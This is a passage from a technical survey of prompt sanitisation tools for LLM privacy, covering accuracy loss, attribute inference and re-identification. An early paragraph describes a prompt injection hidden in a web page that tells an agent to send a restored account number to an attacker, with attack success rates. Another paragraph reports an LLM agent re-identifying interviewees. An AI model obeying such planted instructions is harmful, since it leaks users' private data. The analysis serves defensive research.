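The gap in the first column is large because early restoration deliberately puts the values back into that text. The second column is more informative about how agents behave. An agent that hadn't seen a value was less likely to write it. The difference of 2.1 points is small but statistically clear, and a second agent model showed a similar difference of 2.6 points. After deferred restoration, 11.6% of the identifiers appeared in the final actions, as intended, because the recipient needs them.

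Deferred restoration scored 0.11 points higher on helpfulness than early restoration in Ma and colleagues' results, although their text says it scored lower by that amount. The margins of error overlap, so there is no sign that deferring restoration makes the agent less helpful. But it didn't stop the agent from revealing secrets in different words. An LLM judge found leaks in 35.0% of tasks with deferred restoration and 32.0% with early restoration, a difference too small to mean much.

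Restoring values for tools can also expose them to attackers. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or message that the agent reads, telling it to send [ACCOUNT_1] to the attacker. A sanitiser that restores every placeholder in every tool call would then fill in the real account number. In 74 tests of such attacks, 74% succeeded against an unprotected agent, 69% against one with unrestricted restoration, and 64% against one whose sanitiser restored values only for recipients the user had named. None of these differences is statistically clear. Limiting the recipients is still sensible, because a successful attack may then obtain only a placeholder.

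Tools also return new private values, such as the names in a calendar. The sanitiser has to replace these before the agent passes them to the cloud model, using the same map so that a person who already has a placeholder doesn't get a second one.

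## How much accuracy is lost, by kind of task

Hiding a value can have no effect on the answer or ruin it, depending on how the task uses the value. A value can have four roles, and one prompt often contains several of them.

| Role of the value | Example | If a sanitiser replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| It is only a label | "Translate this email to Maria Keller." | Restoration puts the name back and little changes |
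| It opens the model's knowledge | "What are the side effects of methotrexate?" | The model doesn't know which drug to describe |
| It enters a calculation | "What share of my 62,000-euro salary is this bill?" | The user gets a formula or a wrong figure |
| It describes the person | "I am 61. Is this chest pain serious?" | The advice is vaguer, or fits someone else |

Values of the same type can play different roles in different prompts. "Boston" is a label in a letterhead, but in a question about hotels the model needs it to draw on what it knows about the city.

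### Values that are only labels

Translation should lose very little, because a name usually passes through it unchanged. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested Preempt on single English sentences from WMT-14, a standard translation dataset, with 50 sentences each for German and French. Preempt encrypted names and sums of money, and added noise to ages at ε = 1. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The table shows the scores for GPT-4o. It also includes scores for PAPILLON, in which a local model rewrites the request. Those scores come from a comparison that used 100 sentences per language for each type of value.

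| Hidden value | Language | Original prompt | Preempt | PAPILLON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | German | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.175 |
| Ages | German | 0.243 | 0.231 | 0.135 |
| Money | German | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.153 |
| Names | French | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.290 |
| Ages | French | 0.480 | 0.479 | 0.409 |
| Money | French | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.299 |

Preempt lowered GPT-4o's scores by at most 0.017 points. With Gemini 1.5, five of the six scores went up, so differences this small are probably mostly chance. PAPILLON did worse, partly because the cloud model often added text to its translations, such as the original English sentence. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran PAPILLON themselves and acknowledge that a better setup might raise its scores.

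The test was easier for Preempt than normal use would be. To restore names and amounts, the researchers looked up the encrypted values in the translations instead of running the recogniser again, and the recogniser makes more mistakes in German and French. A weaker detector also lowers accuracy. When Llama-3 8B found the private values, GPT-4o's French score for names fell from 0.432 to 0.365, even though the researchers left out sentences in which Llama had missed a value.

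Looking up a fact in a supplied text also works well. GPT-4 generated 30 questions about online orders, such as when a parcel would arrive, and 20 comparisons, such as which of two credit cards had the higher balance. Preempt replaced the values in the text and the question together, and every answer was correct. With only 50 questions, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. The comparisons were also easy, because at ε = 1 and with one-dollar steps, noise moves a balance by only a few dollars and rarely changes which card has the higher one.

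To test longer texts, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used NarrativeQA, a set of questions about summaries of books and films. The summaries average 534 words and eight named characters, and Preempt found and encrypted 92% of these characters. They then measured how similar in meaning each answer was to the one the same model gave from the original summary.

| Model and method | Similarity to the unsanitised answer |
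|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Preempt | 0.934 |
| Gemini 1.5 with Preempt | 0.849 |
| Llama-3 8B with Preempt | 0.839 |
| GPT-4o with PAPILLON | 0.854 |
| GPT-4o with Preempt, names not restored | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o with Preempt, compared with an unrelated answer | 0.146 |

Answers with the false names left in still scored 0.523, so a similarity of 0.934 does not mean that 93.4% of the answers were right. The gap between 0.934 and 1 could come from restoration failing about one time in seven, or entirely from harmless rewording. GPT-4o with Preempt scored 0.510 against the correct answers, but this doesn't settle the question because the comparison has no matching score for the original summaries.

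Answers to open-ended questions seem to lose more accuracy. Li and colleagues tested PRIV-QA on questions about texts full of personal details, using GPT-4o to compare its answers with answers to the original prompts. PRIV-QA's answers were as good or better for 74.5% of the English questions and 68.2% of the Chinese ones. Some of the loss comes from PRIV-QA's optional scrambling of ordinary words. With GPT-4-turbo in English, scrambling lowered the BLEU score against unprotected answers from 0.641 to 0.563. Li and colleagues did not test mathematical reasoning, where replacing numbers would probably do more damage.

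Two tests of tools that redact prompts seem to conflict. *Redakto* (2026) finds no substantial loss of utility in most cases, even after accounting for how many private values a text contains. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judge preferred the answer to the original prompt for 78% of 50 prompts with personal information and 80% of 50 prompts with secrets such as passwords. The second test used a small model with 4 billion parameters to write the answers. It also apparently didn't restore the hidden values, so a judge that knew the user's question would naturally prefer the answer with the right names in it.

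### Names that open the model's knowledge

A model often needs the name of a drug, company or city to recall relevant facts that the user hasn't typed. If the name is replaced, restoring it afterwards doesn't add those facts to the answer, as with the tax benefits of Wyoming. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a question about a product code. If Preempt changes the code, the model describes another product or none. They suggest that the user mark the code to be left unchanged, but admit that users can't be expected to do this every time.

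Travel plans are similar. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2026), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, describe a user who wants an itinerary for the Indian towns of Munnar and Tekkady, with flights from Hyderabad to Kochi on 25 January and back on 28 January. Of the seven private values in the prompt, they could replace only one, the state of Kerala, with a placeholder. They could change Munnar to "a popular hill station in South India" and describe the two airports more vaguely, but they had to keep Tekkady and both dates.

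*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods across standard benchmarks. The largest loss, described as "catastrophic", was on RGB, which tests whether a model can answer questions from retrieved documents. Preempt's perfect score on retrieval is less surprising given that its questions only required the model to copy or compare values in a few sentences. Most models improved on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The paper attributes this to fewer false factual claims, which is plausible if hiding a name keeps the model from repeating a popular myth about it.

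In the same comparison, reversible methods such as pseudonyms clearly beat redaction and generalisation, probably because they keep different people distinct.

Classification tasks show the same split. In *Tau-Eval* (2025), anonymisation did little harm to judging whether a film review was positive, but it made fake news detection much less accurate. A review keeps its tone when the director's name is removed, while a news story is much harder to check without knowing who did what and where.

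### Numbers in a calculation

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested calculation on ConvFinQA, in which each question about a company's accounts builds on the previous ones. Preempt added noise to every number except the years before GPT-4o answered. Since noisy inputs rarely give exact answers, the researchers measured relative error, which is the difference between the answer and the correct figure as a share of the correct figure.

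| ε | Error of the best quarter of answers | Median error | Median difference from the unsanitised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | up to 5.8% | 40.0% | 36.6% |
| 0.5 | up to 1.5% | 7.8% | 13.5% |
| 1 | up to 0.8% | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| 2 | up to 0.4% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| No noise | 0% | 0% | – |

Without noise, at least half of the answers were exactly right. Even at ε = 2, the weakest protection in the table, three quarters of the answers were off by at least 0.4%. A median error of 4% may be acceptable for a rough estimate of a company's growth, but it is too large for accounting.

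Calculations can also magnify noise. If revenue rises from 100 to 104, growth is 4%. If noise changes those figures to 101 and 103, the calculated growth falls to about 2%, so an error of about 1% in each input roughly halves the answer.

The worst quarter of the answers is hard to interpret. Their errors start at 99% at ε = 1 and at 1,267% without noise. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that noise may steady the model, but many of the 99% errors probably come from writing percentages as decimals. A model that writes 15% as 0.15 when the answer key has 15 is off by exactly 99%.

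### Details about the person

Age and gender matter most when someone asks for advice. Medical exam questions are one way to measure this, since each describes a patient and has one right answer. Gu and colleagues tested PromptGraph against six other methods on such questions from the MedQA dataset.

PromptGraph tries to avoid hiding details that the rest of the prompt depends on. It gives each phrase a privacy score and each pair of related phrases a weight, based on how much one helps to reconstruct the other. It then looks for the set of phrases to hide that maximises

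total privacy score − *λ* · total weight of the broken links,

where *λ* sets how much the links count. When Gu and colleagues removed the weights, PromptGraph hid more, and the share of private content hidden in MedQA rose from 87.9% to 94.0%. Accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 24.8% to 11.7%. Scores for summarising conversations fell from 0.149 to 0.057. Programming barely suffered, with a drop from 0.536 to 0.514, presumably because a name or password in code is usually just a label.

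These results show that hiding more related details can lower accuracy, but the total loss from sanitising can't be calculated because Gu and colleagues give no scores for the original prompts. MedQA questions have four or five options, so Llama's 24.8% is about what guessing would achieve. The other two models scored between 29% and 34% with every method except InferDPT, whose heavy rewording lowered their scores to 15% and 11%.

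### The theorem of perfect utility

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that Preempt costs nothing on what they call "invariant" prompts. In the notation for utility cost, where *Q* scores an answer, *f* is the cloud model and *D* restores the values, the theorem is

E[*Q*(*p*, *f*(*p*))] = E[*Q*(*p*, *D*(*K*, *f*(*p′*)))].

A prompt is invariant if replacing its private values, or changing them slightly, leaves the answer the same apart from the values themselves. The answer to the sanitised prompt is then the original answer with stand-ins in it, so restoring the private values gives the original text and the same score.

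The assumption is the most important part of the theorem. The theorem also requires restoration to find every stand-in and change nothing else, which real software doesn't always do.

Two of the researchers' examples don't quite fit, including the request for all accounts with more than $2,000. With one-dollar steps and the whole budget of ε = 1, an account holding $2,001 is left off the list 38% of the time, so the two sides of the equation differ.

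The other example is translation. Preempt changed a girl's age from 9 to 11 in a sentence about a player of the board game Go. The translation program OPUS-MT then changed the German word order and replaced the masculine word for "player" with the feminine one. The feminine word happened to correct a mistake, but changing the age had altered other parts of the translation.

### How much of a real prompt the model needs

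How useful the theorem is depends on how many real prompts are invariant. Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, although they weren't testing Preempt. They searched for the version of each prompt that reveals the least while keeping the answer as good as before:

1. GPT-4o finds the private values and writes a vaguer version of each, such as "a city in the U.S." for New York.
2. The search tries a placeholder and the vaguer version for each value on its own. If both spoil the answer, the value stays as it is.
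3. It then hides all the other values as fully as possible and checks the answer.
4. If the answer is worse, the search loosens one value by one step, from placeholder to vaguer version or from vaguer version to original. It tries the resulting prompts in order, the most private first, using a small model trained to rank them.
5. It stops at the first prompt that passes.

Seven values give up to 3^7 = 2,187 versions, so the order matters. For open-ended prompts, GPT-4o judged whether the restored answer still covered everything the user needed. For multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose the right option five times out of five.

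The open-ended prompts were 176 from ShareGPT and 139 from WildChat, each with at least three kinds of personal information. The multiple-choice questions were 108 from MedQA and 110 from CaseHOLD, a set of legal questions. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models, six of which are in the table. The table shows the share of private values that a placeholder could replace and the share that had to stay unchanged. The remaining values had to be made less specific.

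| Model | Open-ended: placeholder was enough | Open-ended: had to stay | Multiple choice: placeholder was enough | Multiple choice: had to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 5.7% | 97.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 7.6% | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 14.0% | 97.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 18.1% | 91.7% | 3.7% |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 69.7% | 32.1% | 56.2% |

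GPT-5 did not need most of the private values in these prompts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models need less private information. This holds for the most and least capable models but not across the whole range, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen needed less than the much larger Exaone.

The multiple-choice figures are probably too optimistic, because Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that all nine models had answered correctly five times from the original text. That removes the hard questions, where the choice between two diagnoses might depend on a patient's age. The filter may also explain why the smallest Qwen did so badly. The researchers switched off random variation when filtering, so a model that guessed correctly once would usually do so all five times, and almost any change to the prompt could then lead it to a wrong answer.

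For the open-ended prompts, the search may overstate how much a sanitiser can hide, because it tries many versions of each prompt and GPT-4o could pass a bad answer by mistake each time. In a test with 90 people, though, they preferred the answer to the original prompt only slightly more often than the answer to the reduced one (32.6% against 30.5% of the time), and otherwise saw no difference. When the search accepted answers one point worse on a ten-point scale, the preferences were 42.5% for the original and 26.6% for the reduced prompt.

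Most private values aren't needed for a good answer, but replacing every value in a prompt can still harm it. The ShareGPT prompts contain about 6.8 private values each. If each value independently had an 85.7% chance of being replaceable, only about 35% of such prompts could have all their values replaced without harm. The true share is probably higher, because needed values tend to occur together, as in the travel example. Prompts with only one or two names should also do better, since the researchers chose the ShareGPT prompts for their personal content. Still, Zhou and colleagues found that hiding every detected value often spoiled the answer.

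The search can't protect anyone's prompt, because it needs the cloud model's answer to the original as a reference. A practical sanitiser would have to predict which values matter, and models are bad at this. When asked to choose directly for the ShareGPT prompts, GPT-5 used placeholders for only 13.8% of the values, made 55.7% vaguer and left 30.5% unchanged, which would have sent the provider far more than necessary.

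### Why similar prompts can give different answers

Some studies measure how closely the sanitised prompt resembles the original instead of evaluating the answers. This is easier, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. If "Wyoming" is changed to "Texas" in a long question about state taxes, the two prompts are almost identical, but the answer is about the wrong state. Replacing every name in a long guest list makes the prompts look quite different, yet the seating plan can be perfect once the names are restored.

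Li and colleagues' results for English show how much the two measures can differ. Both columns use BLEU, but the prompts and GPT-4-turbo's answers came from different parts of the test set.

| Method | Sanitised prompt compared with original | Final answer compared with unprotected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.931 | 0.241 |
| PRIV-QA without scrambling | 0.934 | 0.641 |
| PRIV-QA with scrambling | 0.037 | 0.563 |

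The unscrambled version of PRIV-QA changed the prompts about as much as Hide and Seek did, but its answers were much closer to those given for unprotected prompts. Much of that difference probably comes from restoration, which comparing prompts does not measure. When PRIV-QA also scrambled the prompt, the result had almost nothing in common with the original, yet the answers were still far better than Hide and Seek's.

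*Tau-Eval* tests this more broadly by checking whether five general text measures predict performance on specific tasks. They mostly didn't, except on MedNLI, where the task is to decide whether one clinical statement follows from another. MedNLI's texts are short, so changing a single word is more likely to affect both the similarity score and the answer.

*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) evaluates redaction by counting facts instead of comparing words. It contains 514 texts by people, companies and governments, 187 security policies stating what to hide, and 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from the texts. A good redaction removes the statements that a policy forbids and keeps the rest. More advanced models were better at removing forbidden statements, but keeping the others remained difficult.

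This measure catches damage that word overlap misses, such as a deleted "not", but it doesn't measure task accuracy. If a policy forbids revealing Maria Keller's salary, removing it doesn't lower the score, even though she needs it to work out what share of her pay the bill is.

The safest measure is the one closest to what the user wants. For translation, that can be BLEU alongside a check that the names and amounts are right. An LLM that judges letters and advice should be given the answers with the private values restored. Comparing two answers to the same original prompt also helps, because it shows how much a model's answers vary when nothing is hidden.

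### Predicting the loss before sending

In *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, Carpentier, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a small local model to try to predict whether a sanitised prompt would get a bad answer, before the user paid for it. The sanitising they studied is harsher than replacing names. It adds noise to every word or piece of a word and picks a similar one as the replacement. At one setting, "Emily Carter" became "Rachel guiName".

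The amount of noise alone is a poor guide to the result. Carpentier and colleagues had Llama-3 8B summarise 1,500 news texts and measured how similar each summary was to the original text. Without noise, the average was 0.86. At ε = 500, a fifth of the summaries scored below 0.25 and another fifth above 0.62. (These values of ε depend on how the model represents words, so they can't be compared with Preempt's.)

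Their predictor works in four steps:

1. The small local model summarises both the original text and the sanitised one.
2. The software measures how similar each summary, and the sanitised text itself, is to the original.
3. A statistical model combines these three scores with ε to predict how good the cloud model's summary will be.
4. If the prediction is too low, the user can reduce the noise or let the local model do the task from the original text.

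The last option reveals nothing to the provider. It is also safer than sending one version after another until the answer is good enough, because the provider could combine the versions to recover the original.

Predictions for Llama-3 8B based on ε alone were too optimistic by more than 0.1 for 19% of the texts. The best version of the predictor reduced this to 7%, and the paper bases its claim of saving up to 12% of prompts on this reduction. The average saving across four setups was 7.75%. In the best version, the local model also corrected the grammar of the noisy text before either model summarised it, so some of the gain may come from easier texts. Without that correction, the share of texts with such errors fell only to 14–16%.

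The predictor can also miss an error in a single fact, because it measures quality by similarity to the original text. A summary that got only a salary wrong would still be very similar, so the software would predict a good result and send the prompt.

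## What the provider can still work out from a sanitised prompt

Even if a sanitiser replaces every name, number and address in a prompt, the provider still reads the rest and can often work out more from it than the user meant to reveal.

The provider can sometimes guess a hidden value from the surrounding text. In "I live in [PLACE_1] and can see the Eiffel Tower from my kitchen", [PLACE_1] is very likely Paris.

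The provider can also infer attributes, meaning facts about a person such as location, income or health. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) describe a commuter who complains online about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre. Similarly, a question about a drug reveals a likely illness. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that replacing the drug with a similar one doesn't help much, because similar drugs treat similar conditions.

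Finally, the provider can link records that share a detail. Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *PRISM* with two records. In one, a person whose name is hidden "owns a black dog and often goes for a walk after dinner", and in the other, the owner of the black dog throws out rubbish on Tuesdays. Together, the records reveal more about this person's routine than either does alone. Zhan and colleagues write that the link re-identifies the owner, Bob, but neither record contains his name, and a town may have hundreds of black dogs. The link is convincing only within a small group, such as the residents of one street, and naming Bob would take a further record.

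### Guessing hidden values from context

Gu and colleagues tested recovery and attribute inference on PromptGraph and six other methods. Their simulated provider saw the sanitised prompt and the model's reply, but not the map. The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over medical questions, conversations to summarise and programming tasks.

| Method | Private content hidden | Exact values recovered | Attributes inferred |
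|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 62.0% | 8.7% | 70.0% |
| Hide and Seek | 73.4% | 28.3% | 70.5% |
| InferDPT | 81.2% | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| PromptGraph | 87.3% | 4.5% | 34.7% |
| PromptGraph without context scores | 81.1% | 23.3% | 55.5% |

Hide and Seek hid more than the patterns did, yet the attacker recovered exact values from its prompts over three times as often. A likely reason is that patterns mostly hide strings such as phone numbers, which nobody can guess from context. Hide and Seek also hides names and places, which can often be inferred from the surrounding words.

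The context scores in the last row are PromptGraph's way of finding clues that no detector would flag. It calculates them as follows:

1. A local program estimates how strongly the whole prompt points to each sensitive attribute.
2. It covers one phrase and estimates again.
3. The largest drop for any attribute is the phrase's context score. For phrase *i* in prompt *q*, this is the maximum over attributes *a* of *G*(*a* | *q*) − *G*(*a* | *q* without *i*), or zero if nothing drops.
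4. The phrase's privacy score is its context score or its detector score, whichever is higher.

"Hook turn" should get a high context score for location, although it is neither a name nor a number. The phrases that help an attacker are often the ones the model needs. When Gu and colleagues removed the context scores, recovery rose fivefold, but answer scores rose from 0.536 to 0.650 for programming and from 0.149 to 0.197 for summaries.

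The attribute test probably favours PromptGraph. An attack succeeds even if it finds only the type of a hidden value, and typed placeholders such as [PERSON_1] reveal the type on purpose, while PromptGraph's labels don't. The test also leaves out records the provider already holds about the user, so it doesn't measure linkage.

### Inferring what the user never typed

Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled eight attributes by hand, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4 agreed with 85.5% of the labels that the researchers were fairly sure of. They then used Microsoft's Azure service to mask the names, places, organisations, dates, ages and other numbers that it detected. GPT-4 still identified location correctly 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

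Some of that 55% must come from detection errors. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% for the attributes that people found easiest to read off, many of which were stated outright, and a perfect detector would have lowered it further. It fell from 77.9% to 64.2% for attributes that took some reasoning, where better detection would help less because there is often no name or number to find. The profiles averaged 11 comments each, so one short prompt should reveal less, but a long chat history could reveal more. The labels are the researchers' own judgements, which may be wrong about a user, and GPT-4 could make the same mistakes.

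If a language model can spot such clues, it can also help to remove them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, built a system that does this in rounds:

1. One model tries to infer the attributes and explains which clues it used.
2. Another model rewrites the passages that contain those clues.
3. They repeat this until the attributes can no longer be inferred or a set number of rounds is over.

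On 426 of the Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original text, 66.3% after Azure had masked the values it detected, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. Rewriting worked best on precise details. Three rounds cut accuracy on cities to 1.3%, compared with 24.6% for Azure, but GPT-4 still got 46.1% of countries right. Accuracy can't fall to zero, because a model can also guess from stereotypes, such as that someone who writes about lipstick is probably a woman.

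Participants in a 50-person study would have used 93% of the rewritten texts in place of the originals, compared with 37% of Azure's. But Staab and colleagues were rewriting online comments, which only have to read well. They did not test whether a rewritten prompt still gets a useful answer.

Later work has mostly dealt with the system's dependence on a strong model. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that the text can lose most of its usefulness when a small local model rewrites it. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters came close to GPT-4 in the original tests, but few laptops can run it. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) limits this loss by changing less of the text. After several rounds of rewriting, it compares the result with the original to find the risky phrases, generates several replacements for them, and leaves the other words alone.

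### Working out who the person is

An inferred attribute is more serious when it helps to identify someone. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 100 profiles from US census data and had GPT-4.1 write a text about each, such as a chatbot conversation or a transcript of a doctor's appointment. Each text contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five quasi-identifiers, such as date of birth, state and occupation. After a tool had anonymised the text, GPT-4.1 tried to infer these details.

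A person counted as re-identified if their direct identifier was correctly inferred. Otherwise, a statistical model estimated the chance that someone in the US population who matched the inferred details was the right person. A chance above one in five also counted as re-identification, which corresponds to fewer than five people matching those details.

| Tool | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
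|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's anonymising prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Staab and colleagues' system, told exactly what to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Staab and colleagues' system, with Presidio's list of types | 56% | 84% | 26% |

When details appeared in standard form, the tools removed most direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from quasi-identifiers. Krčo and colleagues also tested texts with no direct identifiers, as if a detector had already found them all. Presidio's re-identification rate still reached 60% as they increased the number of quasi-identifiers from three to nine. When details were implied, the attacker inferred fewer of them and so re-identified fewer people, but the tools hardly reduced the risk from these details.

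These rates don't apply to the average person, because Krčo and colleagues chose people whose five quasi-identifiers made them almost unique. The possible details also included a full date of birth, which is far more revealing than an age. The last two rows give a more useful comparison. The same system's rate rose from 2% to 56% when its list of things to hide no longer matched the text, and there is no way to know in advance which details will identify a sanitiser's next user.

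The benchmark estimates whether someone could be found, but does not include a search for them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to identify real people. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts in which an AI interviewed 125 scientists about their work. An agent with web search examined the transcripts of the 33 who discussed their past research. It named 11 of them, and the researchers judged 9 of those names correct, though they could not verify this fully. Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish their work under their own names. But the transcripts resemble the prompts that professionals write, and the agent worked from what the scientists had said about their projects.

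A provider usually knows whose account a prompt came from, so the risk of being re-identified from the text matters to account holders mainly if they use an intermediary that forwards prompts without account details. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) notes that such an intermediary offers no formal guarantee against re-identification either, because the provider still sees the text. Patients, clients and colleagues mentioned in someone else's prompt face the risk whether or not the prompt goes through an intermediary.

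### Making details vaguer

A sanitiser can make quasi-identifiers less specific instead of hiding them. Suppose Northfield Clinic is in Freiburg, in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, and Maria Keller asks where to complain about a doctor there. Each German state has its own medical chamber to handle such complaints.

| What the prompt mentions | What the answer can include |
|---|---|
| Northfield Clinic | The clinic's own complaints office and the right medical chamber |
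| A clinic in Freiburg | The right medical chamber and local advice centres |
| A clinic in Baden-Württemberg | The right medical chamber |
| A clinic in southern Germany | A general explanation, or a list of several chambers |

At each step, more clinics fit the description and the advice gets less specific. Maria can sometimes avoid the loss by asking for all the options and choosing the right one herself, as with the list of chambers. That doesn't work if she wants to know whether this particular clinic has a good reputation.

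Privacy depends on how many people fit all the details together. In a town of 5,000 where 1.5% of people are 61 and 2% are nurses, "a 61-year-old nurse" fits 1.5 people on average, if age and job are unrelated. Changing the age to "59 to 63" raises this to about 7.5. Keeping the exact age but replacing the town with a district of 100,000 people raises it to 30. It is better to blur the town in a medical question, since the age may affect the answer, and the age in a question about local bus services.

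Grötzner and Tippe (2026), in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, automate this choice. Their "gateway" is a language model with written rules based on European data protection law and German law on trade secrets. It imagines a determined outsider who can search the internet and public records, and changes the prompt as little as possible until at least five people or organisations seem to fit. In symbols, it minimises the difference Δ(*p*, *p′*) between the original and the sanitised prompt, subject to *k*(*p′*) ≥ 5, where *k* is the estimated group size. It works in this order:

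1. Remove sensitive details that the task doesn't need.
2. Replace names and confidential terms with invented ones.
3. Make other identifying details vaguer, so that "TU Berlin" becomes "a German technical university".
4. Delete anything that would still single someone out.
5. Check the whole text again for revealing combinations.

The group size is the model's estimate, since nobody can count everyone who fits a free-text description. On 127 test prompts, the gateway dealt with 89.9% of the trade secrets that were recognisable only from context, while Presidio dealt with 3.1%. Presidio is a weak baseline here because it has no category for trade secrets. In the 27 hardest prompts, 18.4% of the personal data remained after the gateway's changes. All of it was in requests for career advice, where users described their lives in detail. One request came from a doctoral student in Germany working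 on industrial cybersecurity, and the human experts could not agree on whether five people would fit that description.

Two experts compared the answers to the original and sanitised prompts, and a third settled disagreements. "Moderate" loss means a sound but less precise answer, and "severe" loss means a generic or useless one.

| Prompts | Gateway: severe | Gateway: moderate | Presidio: severe | Presidio: moderate |
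|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 from public collections | 16.0% | 1.3% | 17.3% | 2.7% |
| 25 synthetic, full of private data | 28.0% | 36.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% |
| 27 chosen to be difficult | 14.8% | 33.3% | 40.7% | 29.6% |
| All 127 | 18.1% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 20.5% |

The gateway made a third of the answers worse, and Presidio 43%. The gateway's advantage was largest on the difficult prompts, which were long personal stories that Presidio broke up with labels. On the synthetic prompts, the gateway caused severe losses more often than Presidio, but only by three prompts. In one of these, a user reported error code ACT_005 in a program called PhotoMaster Pro X. The gateway changed the program's name to "ImageEditor Ultimate" and kept the code, which then meant nothing. Grötzner and Tippe conclude that strong privacy and a useful answer are incompatible in such cases. That is true if the program's name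 is the secret, but here the user could probably have left the name in and removed only the licence key.

The gateway isn't yet practical on a user's own machine. The three small local models that Grötzner and Tippe tried, with up to 12 billion parameters, could not reliably detect health and other especially sensitive data that the text only implied. The results come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a cloud model that would itself receive the original prompt. Gemini took an average of 14 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.03 seconds for Presidio.

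A description that fits five people can still reveal something private about them. If all five have the same illness, the provider learns the illness without knowing which of them the prompt is about. Grötzner and Tippe accept this limitation because an answer about an illness has to mention it. They also tested only single prompts, and details spread over several messages can together identify a person.

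### Does sanitising create a false sense of safety?

Ganesh and colleagues argue that sanitising can mislead people because it treats privacy as a property of words. They prefer Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who shares what about whom, with whom, for what purpose and under what conditions. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's depression, but shouldn't tell the patient's employer. A typical sanitiser would treat a letter to the specialist and a letter to the employer the same way, replacing the patient's name and leaving the diagnosis.

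Ganesh and colleagues illustrate the argument with three imaginary users. Avery wants a marathon training plan and worries about targeted advertising. Sasha summarises confidential documents for a company. Tao, who is not a native English speaker, wants help with casual emails and would rather not share unnecessary identifying details. The researchers think that sanitising may suit Tao but fails the other two.

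They are right about Avery, because advertisers can use the topic of a conversation and the account it came from, and a sanitiser changes neither. Sasha's case depends on what the documents contain. Replacing names may not hide a planned merger, as Presidio's results on trade secrets suggest, but replacing the bank details in a customer list removes most of what a thief would want.

Their claim that sanitisers encourage people to share more is plausible, but they offer it as a possibility and did not measure it. Testing it would mean comparing what people type with and without a sanitiser. Their evidence is about how researchers and companies present these tools. Of 31 papers on prompt privacy, more than three quarters proposed methods for every kind of use, and more than half did not discuss limitations. All 11 tools they found were meant for general use, and one product they cite is advertised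 as a "privacy firewall".

Replacement still protects secrets that someone could use directly, such as card numbers and passwords, because the surrounding text gives almost no help in guessing them. Even if the provider can work out the first six digits of a 16-digit card number from the name of the bank, a billion possible numbers pass the checksum. Several designs guarantee little more than this. The proofs for Veil-Then-Reveal and Preempt, for example, cover the replaced values but not the surrounding text.

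The experiments support this reply for account numbers and similar strings. In one test by Krčo and colleagues, where each text contained a single direct identifier in standard form, GPT-4.1 missed only 1% of the identifiers. But in the chat histories that Zaman and Garimella studied, far more messages revealed something about work, habits or mood than contained such strings, and a sanitiser usually leaves those details in the prompt.

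How well replacing a name hides a person depends on what else the prompt says about them. Replacing a colleague's name in a two-line email hides their identity from almost everyone outside the company. But if the prompt is a three-page reference that lists the colleague's degrees, employers and publications, anyone with a search engine could probably find the name.

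## Letting a local model rewrite the request: PAPILLON

Most of the systems described so far edit parts of the user's prompt and send the rest as written. A different approach keeps the whole prompt on the user's side. A trusted local model reads it and writes a new request without the private details. The cloud model answers that request, and the local model uses the answer to reply to the original prompt. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) called this task "privacy-conscious delegation". Later work usually starts from the paper's system, also called PAPILLON.

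### Maria Keller's prompt, rewritten

PAPILLON uses the same local model twice. The model first acts as the "prompt creator", turning the user's prompt into a request for the cloud model. It then acts as the "information aggregator", using the original prompt and the cloud model's answer to write the final reply. The table uses invented texts to show how this might work for Maria's prompt about her clinic bill.

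| Stage | Text | Does the provider see it? |
|---|---|---|
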